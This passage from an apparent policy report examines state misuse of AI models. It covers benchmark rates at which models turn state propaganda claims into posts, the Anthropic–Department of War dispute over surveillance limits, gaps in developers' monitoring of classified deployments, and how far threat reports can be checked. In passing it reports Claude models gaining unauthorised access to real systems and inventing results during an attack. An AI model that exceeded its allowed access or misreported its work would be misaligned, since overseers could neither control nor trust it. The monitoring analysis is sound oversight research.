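A second leak suggests that a shortage of computing power holds such projects back. Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, and has exported its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on leaked minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring whether language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of "harmful" individuals and predict what they would do next. In 2024 the researchers complained of "GPU limitations",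 meaning a shortage of the chips that run AI models. They then shifted towards knowledge graphs, an older kind of database that stores people and the links between them, and looked for ways to get more out of the chips they already had.

Benson and Goldstein credit American export controls and want them tightened, but concede that the controls only cause delay. The sequence of events fits their explanation, although the evidence for that sequence comes from one company's papers, which end in 2024. The retreat gave Geedge's targets only limited protection, because a knowledge graph can still show the police whom a dissident talks to, even though it can't predict anyone's intentions.

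### What InfoOps Bench measured

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested in July 2026 whether a downloaded model would help an operator produce propaganda. The researchers' monitoring system collects about a million items a week from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts the claims, scores how harmful each would be if it were false and widely believed, and discards those that a fact-check finds true. Each week the researchers sample 50 harmful claims and ask 17 models from eight providers to turn them into social media content.

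Each model receives every claim in four framings. The simplest is a plain request for a post, and the most elaborate gives the model the role of a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None of them includes the claim's source. Another model then judges the answers, and its judgments on the main measure matched those of human judges 92.3% of the time. An answer counts as compliance only if its version of the claim is at least as harmful as the original, so a post that leaves out the harmful part does not count.

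The table also gives results for two control tests of 50 claims each. One used uncontroversial political facts, and the other used well-documented statements critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests.

| Models tested | Weights | Complied with state claims | Complied with harmless claims | Complied with China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
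| Claude (three models) | Closed | 9.0–13.2% | 70–72% | 55–83% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25.3% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 (three models) | Closed | 44.5–53.6% | 95–97% | 77–82% |
| DeepSeek V4 (two models) | Open | 61.7–66.6% | 96% | 18–41% |
| Gemini (two models) | Closed | 63.8–65.7% | 98–100% | 90–95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 66.5% | 91% | 86% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 75.6% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.3% | 97% | 97% |
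| Ministral (three models) | Open | 87.9–90.7% | 95–97% | 94–98% |

Quelle and colleagues conclude that most of the models can be co-opted at least some of the time. A simple average of their figures gives 71% compliance for the nine open-weight models and 39% for the eight closed ones. Without the three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, the open-weight average falls to 62%. But compliance depends more on the developer than on whether the weights are open. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied less often than every OpenAI and Google model, and Google's closed Gemini models complied nearly as often as DeepSeek's open ones.

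The plainest request worked best, so inventing a cover story gave an operator no advantage. The Ministral models, the smallest open-weight models in the test, were the most likely to comply and would be the easiest for a poorly equipped office to run. They also added harmful details of their own in more than 60% of answers, while no closed model did so in more than about 2%.

Three of the four Chinese-developed models complied far less with the China-critical prompts than with the harmless ones. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 64 for Kimi K3 and 78 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but by only 7 for Zhipu's GLM 5.2. Some of the Chinese models' apparent resistance to propaganda may therefore be avoidance of political subjects in general. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi could answer.

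Quelle and colleagues reached all 17 models through an online service, so a provider's filters could affect the results. A government running Kimi K3 itself would not face Moonshot's filter and could retrain the model to comply more often. The compliance rates are therefore closer to a minimum for a capable agency. The test was also in English and covered only posts, so it provides little evidence of how readily these models would fill in a file on a dissident.

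### How far open-weight models trail

The estimated gap in ability between open-weight and closed models has shrunk to months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

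Open models are probably more than three months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, where developers have less chance to prepare their models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in July that the model was about six months behind and would do worse in practice than its scores implied.

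A government that has lost its accounts cares less about the difference between three months and ten than about whether it can run the model at all. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least 20 chips. A national ministry can get that many, but a city police unit might not be able to. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card.

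### What a banned government loses

A government that switches from a commercial chatbot to a model it runs itself loses very little in translation, summaries and short posts. None of the four Chinese security operations that Anthropic exposed used the company's most powerful models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly give repetitive, automated tasks to open models, and compiling a daily briefing from thirty articles is such a task. Operators can also reuse their instructions. A study described in King's College London's *AI propaganda factories* found that local models maintain a political persona consistently, and that the design of the persona matters more than the choice of model.

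Better prose would not increase a post's reach much. In February 2026 OpenAI noted that AI-written posts from a single batch had drawn from almost no views to tens of thousands, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular.

Large software projects are different, because small gains in a model's reliability add up over thousands of steps. A developer who loses Claude while building an interception platform has to accept more errors or spend more time checking. But this advantage doesn't last long either. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that in long coding sessions Kimi K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of the year, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant between January and July. Someone starting a copy of Lakana 360 today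 could probably download a model about as good as the ones used to help write the original.

### Why officials still used ChatGPT and Claude

A shortage of computing capacity may partly explain why so many officials and contractors went to the trouble of reaching American models, even if local ones are good enough for office work. Ball suspected that Chinese developers publish their models partly because they lack the capacity to serve customers themselves. An officer whose unit has only an experimental installation of a local model may find a foreign chatbot faster and more convenient.

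Language probably matters as well. Ohlberg notes that Chinese firms have few staff who can write well in foreign languages. They therefore most need a model for foreign-language writing, where they are also least able to check its output, so they have good reason to pay for the best translation they can get.

The political filters in Chinese models may be a third reason. Someone who monitors dissidents routinely handles statements about Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and a domestic chatbot that avoids those subjects would be of little use. InfoOps Bench offers only indirect support, since it asked models to promote such statements rather than summarize or translate them. The explanation also fits hosted chatbots better than models that an agency has retrained.

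Contractors have different incentives from the governments that hire them. The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026) reported that OpenAI traced the campaign against American data centres to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial authorities. Such a company is paid to deliver the posts, and its client bears much of the embarrassment if an American investigator reads the drafts.

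### Do bans only move misuse elsewhere?

These cases lead easily to an argument against bans. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, and Mali's platform runs on a local model. A banned government still has its staff, its targets and a substitute model a few months behind. A ban also pushes the work off a service where somebody might notice it and onto a computer that nobody outside can monitor. By this argument, the company loses its only view of the operation without helping the targets.

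Defenders can reply that moving to a self-run model is harder for some users than others. A ministry with its own chips can move with little difficulty, but a vendor with a half-built product and no hardware may lose months. During that delay, some of the people the system would have found will change their phones or leave the country. This reply is persuasive for a pilot like S2T's but weak for an office that writes briefings.

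A company should ban these accounts because its own model is doing the work. While such an account stays open, Claude keeps writing dossiers about named people, and Anthropic knows it. That is unacceptable even if the government could switch to a model it runs itself. Defenders of bans also point to what the companies learned before they closed the accounts, but this is a weaker reason, because a company that wanted only information would leave the accounts open and watch them.

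AI companies' information about state misuse is likely to run out. Each report they publish gives security agencies another reason to keep their staff off American services, and better open-weight models make that rule easier to follow. The users who remain will increasingly be careless individuals, contractors, and governments without the hardware to run a good model. If OpenAI and Anthropic report fewer state-linked cases in 2027, the drop could mean that governments have given up on the technology or that they are running models on their own machines.

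## The United States government as a customer

The United States government signed contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic under its own name, whereas most of the state-linked users the companies banned hid their location or employer. In 2026 its Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over whether the department could use Claude for any lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans. The lawsuits that followed showed that a developer can see little once its model runs on a government's classified systems.

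### A looser policy and no view of the prompts

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job*, Claude was the only leading model cleared for classified networks from late 2024 until the department made deals with OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026.

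Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary accounts. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had closed the accounts of a Chinese state security bureau for briefing officials on activists abroad, which the bureau could also have described as foreign intelligence. The policy therefore depends partly on who the customer is. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

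Government agencies have practical reasons to want different rules. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

Claude Gov also has weaker monitoring. Its monitor only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything, unlike the filters on the commercial service. Anthropic can't see the scores or the department's prompts, and it can't alter a deployed model or shut it down. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

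These facts come largely from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector. The company had an interest in asserting them, because the government had accused it of being able to interfere with Claude during a military operation. But the government offered no evidence against them and later dropped that accusation. The facts are also awkward for Anthropic, because they mean it could not have checked whether the department respected Anthropic's two prohibitions.

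### The uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He said in a speech that the department wanted AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

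In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, explained why the company did not consider legality a sufficient limit on surveillance. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for a great many people. Amodei said such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. His objection covered only Americans, since he supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence.

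He also objected on technical grounds, warning the department in emails that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but did not rule out such weapons forever.

Accounts differ on whether the Department of War wanted to conduct mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department considered it illegal and had no plans for it. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* cites the reporter Ross Andersen, who wrote that Anthropic learned on 27 February that the department still wanted to use the company's AI on bulk data collected from Americans. Both accounts could be true if officials did not count the analysis of lawfully obtained data as mass surveillance. A contract that bans "mass surveillance"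 without saying what data the ban covers would leave that disagreement unresolved.

### The ultimatum and the exclusion

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

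On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. According to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

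The department's conduct makes it hard to tell how dangerous it believed Anthropic to be. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company an unacceptable national security threat in the memo justifying the designation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei, with whom he was negotiating, that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and Washington, because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found no basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond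 beforehand. Her ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

The Washington case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which in April declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

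On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one. The law the department relied on also covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this word to Anthropic training Claude to decline certain tasks, and did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now call any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions that officials disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

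The rulings differ in large part because the two laws are worded differently. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted, with Lin finding retaliation for speech and the majority finding a contract dispute. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus. Michael's memo contains evidence for both views, since he complains about Anthropic's contract terms and about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

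Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the decision had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Unless a court overturns the September ruling, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for department work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

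Anthropic and the government continued to cooperate during the lawsuits. Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, its most powerful model, and news outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

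OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It announced prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allowed the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", so the effect of the prohibitions depended largely on their exact wording.

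The first published wording on surveillance was weak. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. The wording did not clearly cover the records that worried Amodei, because the government can lawfully buy them and might not regard them as private.

After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced additional terms on 2 March, including that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department agreed that this ruled out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week only raised more questions about what it was willing to do for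 the government.

The new terms were an improvement and addressed Amodei's main example, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for incidental collection. If an analyst searches for a foreign suspect's contacts and the results include hundreds of Americans, the department could say that it had not deliberately monitored them. The surveillance clause also does not protect foreigners abroad.

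OpenAI says the contract will hold the department to current surveillance and weapons laws even if those laws change. The published text supports this claim better for weapons, where it cites a directive by date. For surveillance, it names several laws and refers to "applicable" ones, which could include later amendments. The rest of the contract might settle the question, but OpenAI has published only extracts. Notebookcheck noted that OpenAI's announcement also omitted the contract's value and the specific models covered.

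OpenAI says it can check compliance itself. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls and updates. This software includes classifiers, which sort requests or answers by type. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

OpenAI criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and the court record shows that this was true of Claude Gov. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

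On paper, OpenAI has more means of detecting a violation than Anthropic had. Still, OpenAI's classifiers could not determine from a request to summarise one person's travel records whether that person is American, where the records came from or whether a court approved the search. Officials at the department may know all of this, but nothing OpenAI has published requires them to tell the company.

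### What a developer can see

| | Ordinary account | Claude Gov at the department | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of prompts | Investigators can review them | Anthropic cannot see them | Cleared staff take part, but OpenAI does not say what they can read |
| Automatic checks | Flags and some blocks | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs |
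| Surveillance rule | No tracking of people without consent | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Response to a breach | Warn, suspend or ban the user | Contract remedies, but no means of switching off the model | End the contract |

Anthropic's ordinary investigations did not cover the Claude Gov deployment. The company had no logs to check for patterns of misuse, and it could not close accounts. OpenAI's classifiers may run on its own government deployment, but the company has not said whether its investigators can search past conversations or suspend one official's access without ending the whole contract.

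A developer cannot necessarily see how its model is used when the model is deployed through a cloud. The department reached Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and Anthropic's role was to supply the model. OpenAI also deploys through a cloud, but says it operates the safety software there. What the developer can see depends on who runs the software between the user and the model, who keeps the records, and whether the developer may read them. If only the cloud provider holds the logs, it must look for abuse itself or let the developer do so.

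Limits on data retention create a different problem, because the developer may see each request but not keep it. In the earlier example, a user has a thousand dissidents' posts translated in two months, or about 17 a day. A developer that must delete requests after seven days never has more than about 117 of them. If it can't keep any, investigators can't reconstruct the series, although a filter can still block an openly harmful request.

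The developer could keep a less revealing record than the text, such as a count of flagged requests for each user. Claude Gov's risk scores are such a record and could help reveal a pattern if someone with authority examined them. The court's order does not say who in the government reads them. OpenAI's announcement does not say how long it may keep the department's prompts.

### What takes the place of an investigation

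Contracts have the most effect before a government starts using a model. Anthropic could not detect a breach of its two prohibitions, but it could refuse to drop them, and its refusal made the matter public. Once use begins, a contract helps only if someone learns of a breach. Even then, ending the contract is drastic because it also cuts off every legitimate user. In *AI #158*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that contract language would stop the government in a serious fight over national security.

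A Claude model trained to decline a task may also decline it on a classified network, where Anthropic cannot see how it is used. As on the commercial service, this training works best for plainly harmful requests. The D.C. Circuit's decision now makes such training riskier for companies. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. A developer that wants to keep its government business therefore has an incentive to train fewer refusals into the models it sells to the government.

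Company staff with security clearances can understand context that a classifier misses, but only if the government customer shows them the work. They must keep classified information secret, so they could not describe an abuse in a public threat report, but they could raise it inside the company or with an official watchdog.

A developer without logs can also ask questions, but Anthropic's experience may discourage others from doing so. An unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was practical, legal or moral. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the government identified no attempt to stop it. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company.

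Most of the checking therefore falls to the government. The department and cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into service, but those tests show how the model behaves, not whether officials later use it lawfully. The department's lawyers and inspector general, Congress and sometimes judges are responsible for checking that. They have powers that no AI company has, such as compelling testimony, but they can use them only if they know a programme exists, and the people under surveillance are rarely able to tell them.

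### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In a brief filed for the government in Washington, summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander who had to make such a call would depend on the company's answer, and this worry was more serious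 while Claude was the only leading model on classified networks.

Anthropic's supporters answer that a company can refuse to supply a service without stopping the government from getting it elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly told employees that they might approve of one military action and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. The companies prohibit whole categories of use, whatever the operation.

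Much of the disagreement over surveillance is about whether existing law limits it enough. A contract for "all lawful uses" may currently allow agencies to analyse purchased records about Americans without a warrant, but it would not if Congress required one. The government's position leaves people exposed wherever the law is out of date, but under Anthropic's, unelected executives choose the protections.

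*Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) argues that company rules are undemocratic and brittle, and that only public law can give robust protection. The concern about brittleness is well founded, because a company can change its terms under pressure and the department can switch suppliers. But legislation takes time, and until it passes, a company still has to decide what it will sell, even if it decides to agree to every lawful use.

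### American agencies and the threat reports

Threat reports on the best-documented cases, including the one linked to UAE officials, do not identify any American agency as the user or describe any government using a model under its own contract with the developer.

This is very weak evidence about how American agencies use AI. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts in Claude Gov, so its threat reports would contain no cases from there even if abuse were common. The looser policy also allows the department to do some hacking and intelligence work that would get an ordinary user banned. Both companies choose which cases to publish, and they have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing a large customer, although there is no evidence that either has suppressed a case.

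An absence of reported abuse would be stronger evidence about ordinary accounts than about classified networks. If an American official used a personal ChatGPT or Claude subscription to profile critics, the company could detect the pattern and ban the account as it would anyone else's. Abuse on a classified network is more likely to come to light through an inspector general, a congressional inquiry or a leak.

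## What outsiders can check, and what monitoring costs users

OpenAI and Anthropic also choose which foreign cases to publish, and publishing some of them helps their business. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed a campaign, likely from China, against the data centres the AI industry needs. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which has sought funding to build data centres in the United States, "is not a neutral party".

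### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

The people behind the banned ChatGPT accounts posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and asked for short comments and images in English. Some asked for comic strips about rising prices at a power grid operator's auctions, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results with links to genuine news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. The ChatGPT users also uploaded a document about their objectives and creating social media accounts that platforms would not detect. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, but it does not name the company or the provinces.

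Hardly anyone noticed the posts. OpenAI describes this campaign and "Tech and Tariffs", then gives a single rating of Category 1 on the Breakout Scale. CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2, but either rating would mean the posts had no significant audience.

The report itself got more attention, because prominent Americans were already blaming China for local opposition to data centres. According to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had spoken of "foreign-sourced dark money". The investor Kevin O'Leary had accused two Utah organisations of working for the Chinese government against his planned data centre, and both denied it. A week before OpenAI published its report, the chairman of the House energy committee asked for a briefing on Chinese influence. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and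 Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel such claims.

OpenAI's evidence, a few unpopular accounts on X, does not show that China pays anyone in Utah. Nimmo told reporters that the debate over data centres had existed before the operation tried to interfere in it, and NPR cited a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, said his team had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort. Global Times' *OpenAI's China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence* quoted an analyst who treated the campaign's failure to spread as a sign that the accusation was baseless, but a campaign can exist and still fail to spread.

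An outsider could confirm the public part of the story by searching for the posts, following their links and counting the reactions, but couldn't tell from the posts who wrote them. The prompts, VPN connections and uploaded document are in OpenAI's records. OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or the dates of the campaign, though TechSpot reports that it ran from late 2025 to early 2026. X could compare the accounts' login data with OpenAI's findings. If OpenAI had named the company, journalists could also have looked for its government contracts.

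OpenAI's commercial interest probably did not distort its account of the campaign's reach, since a company trying to discredit opponents of data centres would be unlikely to stress that their concerns were sincere and that the foreign posts had failed. That interest is more likely to have affected the decision to publicise such a small campaign. OpenAI defended the decision by citing a precedent from 2022, when Spamouflage attacked the rare earths company Lynas over a planned plant in Texas. ASPI and the security firm Mandiant had documented that episode, so outsiders can check it without relying on OpenAI. The precedent makes it more plausible that Chinese operators would attack a strategic American industry, but it does not identify who was behind this campaign.

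### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's findings about a Chinese hacking campaign met much more resistance from experts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, said that attackers had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The next day, the company corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

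Security researchers complained that they could neither check Anthropic's report nor use it. The Stack quoted a specialist known as djnn, who said such reports normally include web domains, fingerprints of malicious files, the addresses attackers used, and a description of the attackers' behaviour matched to a standard catalogue of techniques. Anthropic had published none of these. The Stack contrasted this with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which provided indicators for another group that probably used language models.

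The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published such models, so he also had an interest in the argument.

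Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms and research labs it had sharing agreements with, but did not want to release them publicly. He explained part of the attribution but said he could not disclose all of the evidence. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group's members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

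The following month, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave more details under oath. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. He also said that Claude had frequently invented results, that people had approved the important steps, and that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques. This answered some of Easterly's questions. Graham also used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, so Anthropic's finding, like OpenAI's, supported a policy the company wanted. The oath makes his statements more credible, but the committee heard a summary of the logs and did not inspect them.

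In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) supplied a version of the missing mapping by matching the group's activity to 30 techniques in the standard catalogue. By September, Anthropic was including indicators with some of its hacking cases. It also connected the Russian operation GTG-20006 to a method that Microsoft had described independently in July. Defenders can do much more with the GTG-20006 case than with the November one.

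Outsiders still can't check the 80 to 90% estimate, which depends on what Anthropic counted. People built the software that directed Claude, which Klein said was the hardest part of the operation. A count of tasks gives far more weight to thousands of small requests to Claude than to that design work. Published indicators would help a victim recognise an intruder, but they wouldn't show how much of the intrusion a model carried out.

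Surveillance cases are even harder to check. A fake news site has a web address, so the French agency VIGINUM could correct OpenAI's rating of "Stop News", but a summary of an exile's social media posts may exist only in Anthropic's logs and on a police computer. Nothing Anthropic has published would let a researcher confirm that a police academy user listed ten citizens for "control". Publishing the citizens' names as proof could put them in more danger.

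An independent reviewer could examine the logs in confidence and say whether they support the company's conclusions. In 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic said it planned to work with the evaluator METR on an independent review. The same arrangement could work for threat reports. It would be most useful for cases with no public traces, but the reviewer, as well as the company, would have to read private conversations.

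### The missing numbers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. It does not break the total down by type of misuse, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those accounts were linked to states.

The company's appeal figures give a rough idea of its mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of the number appealed. In the second half of 2025, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%. The rise could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

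Neither percentage is the share of all bans that were wrong. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, about 0.4% of Anthropic's bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, because people running spam accounts have little reason to appeal, though some innocent users also give up or never learn that they can. The totals don't show how often Anthropic makes mistakes in state-linked cases, which depend on much more human judgement than spam bans do.

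The companies also don't publish how many accounts their investigators examined and then cleared. That figure would show how much innocent activity investigators read for each operator they find. As the base-rate example showed, even a very good detector could flag about a thousand innocent users for every operator.

Most of the surveillance cases also lack a published starting date, although companies can choose to publish such timing, as Anthropic did in the espionage case. Anthropic detected that operation in less than two weeks, then spent ten days banning accounts and tracing it. That was fast, but it is a single case that reflected well on the company, so it may not be typical.

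Unpublished cases make trends hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that the share of actors with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. But they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. People outside Anthropic can't check whether the excluded accounts followed the same pattern.

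Anthropic notified organisations affected by the espionage campaign, but does not mention notifying the dissidents targeted in its surveillance cases. OpenAI named several Chinese critics abroad whom the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators had tried to harass, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi, but did not say whether it had contacted them first. The report may have served as a warning to any of them who read it.

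An AI company should normally warn a person under surveillance if it has good evidence of the surveillance, the person's name and a public contact address. An exile who learns that a security bureau has a file on them could warn relatives, change their travel plans or be more suspicious of a friendly stranger. They have fewer ways to respond than a hacked company, which usually has a security team that can change passwords and fix the vulnerability. A vague warning could also frighten them without helping. The AI company should publish how many people it warned and how many it decided not to warn.

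A company could release all of these numbers as yearly totals, without revealing a single conversation or any detection thresholds.

### Disclosure rules

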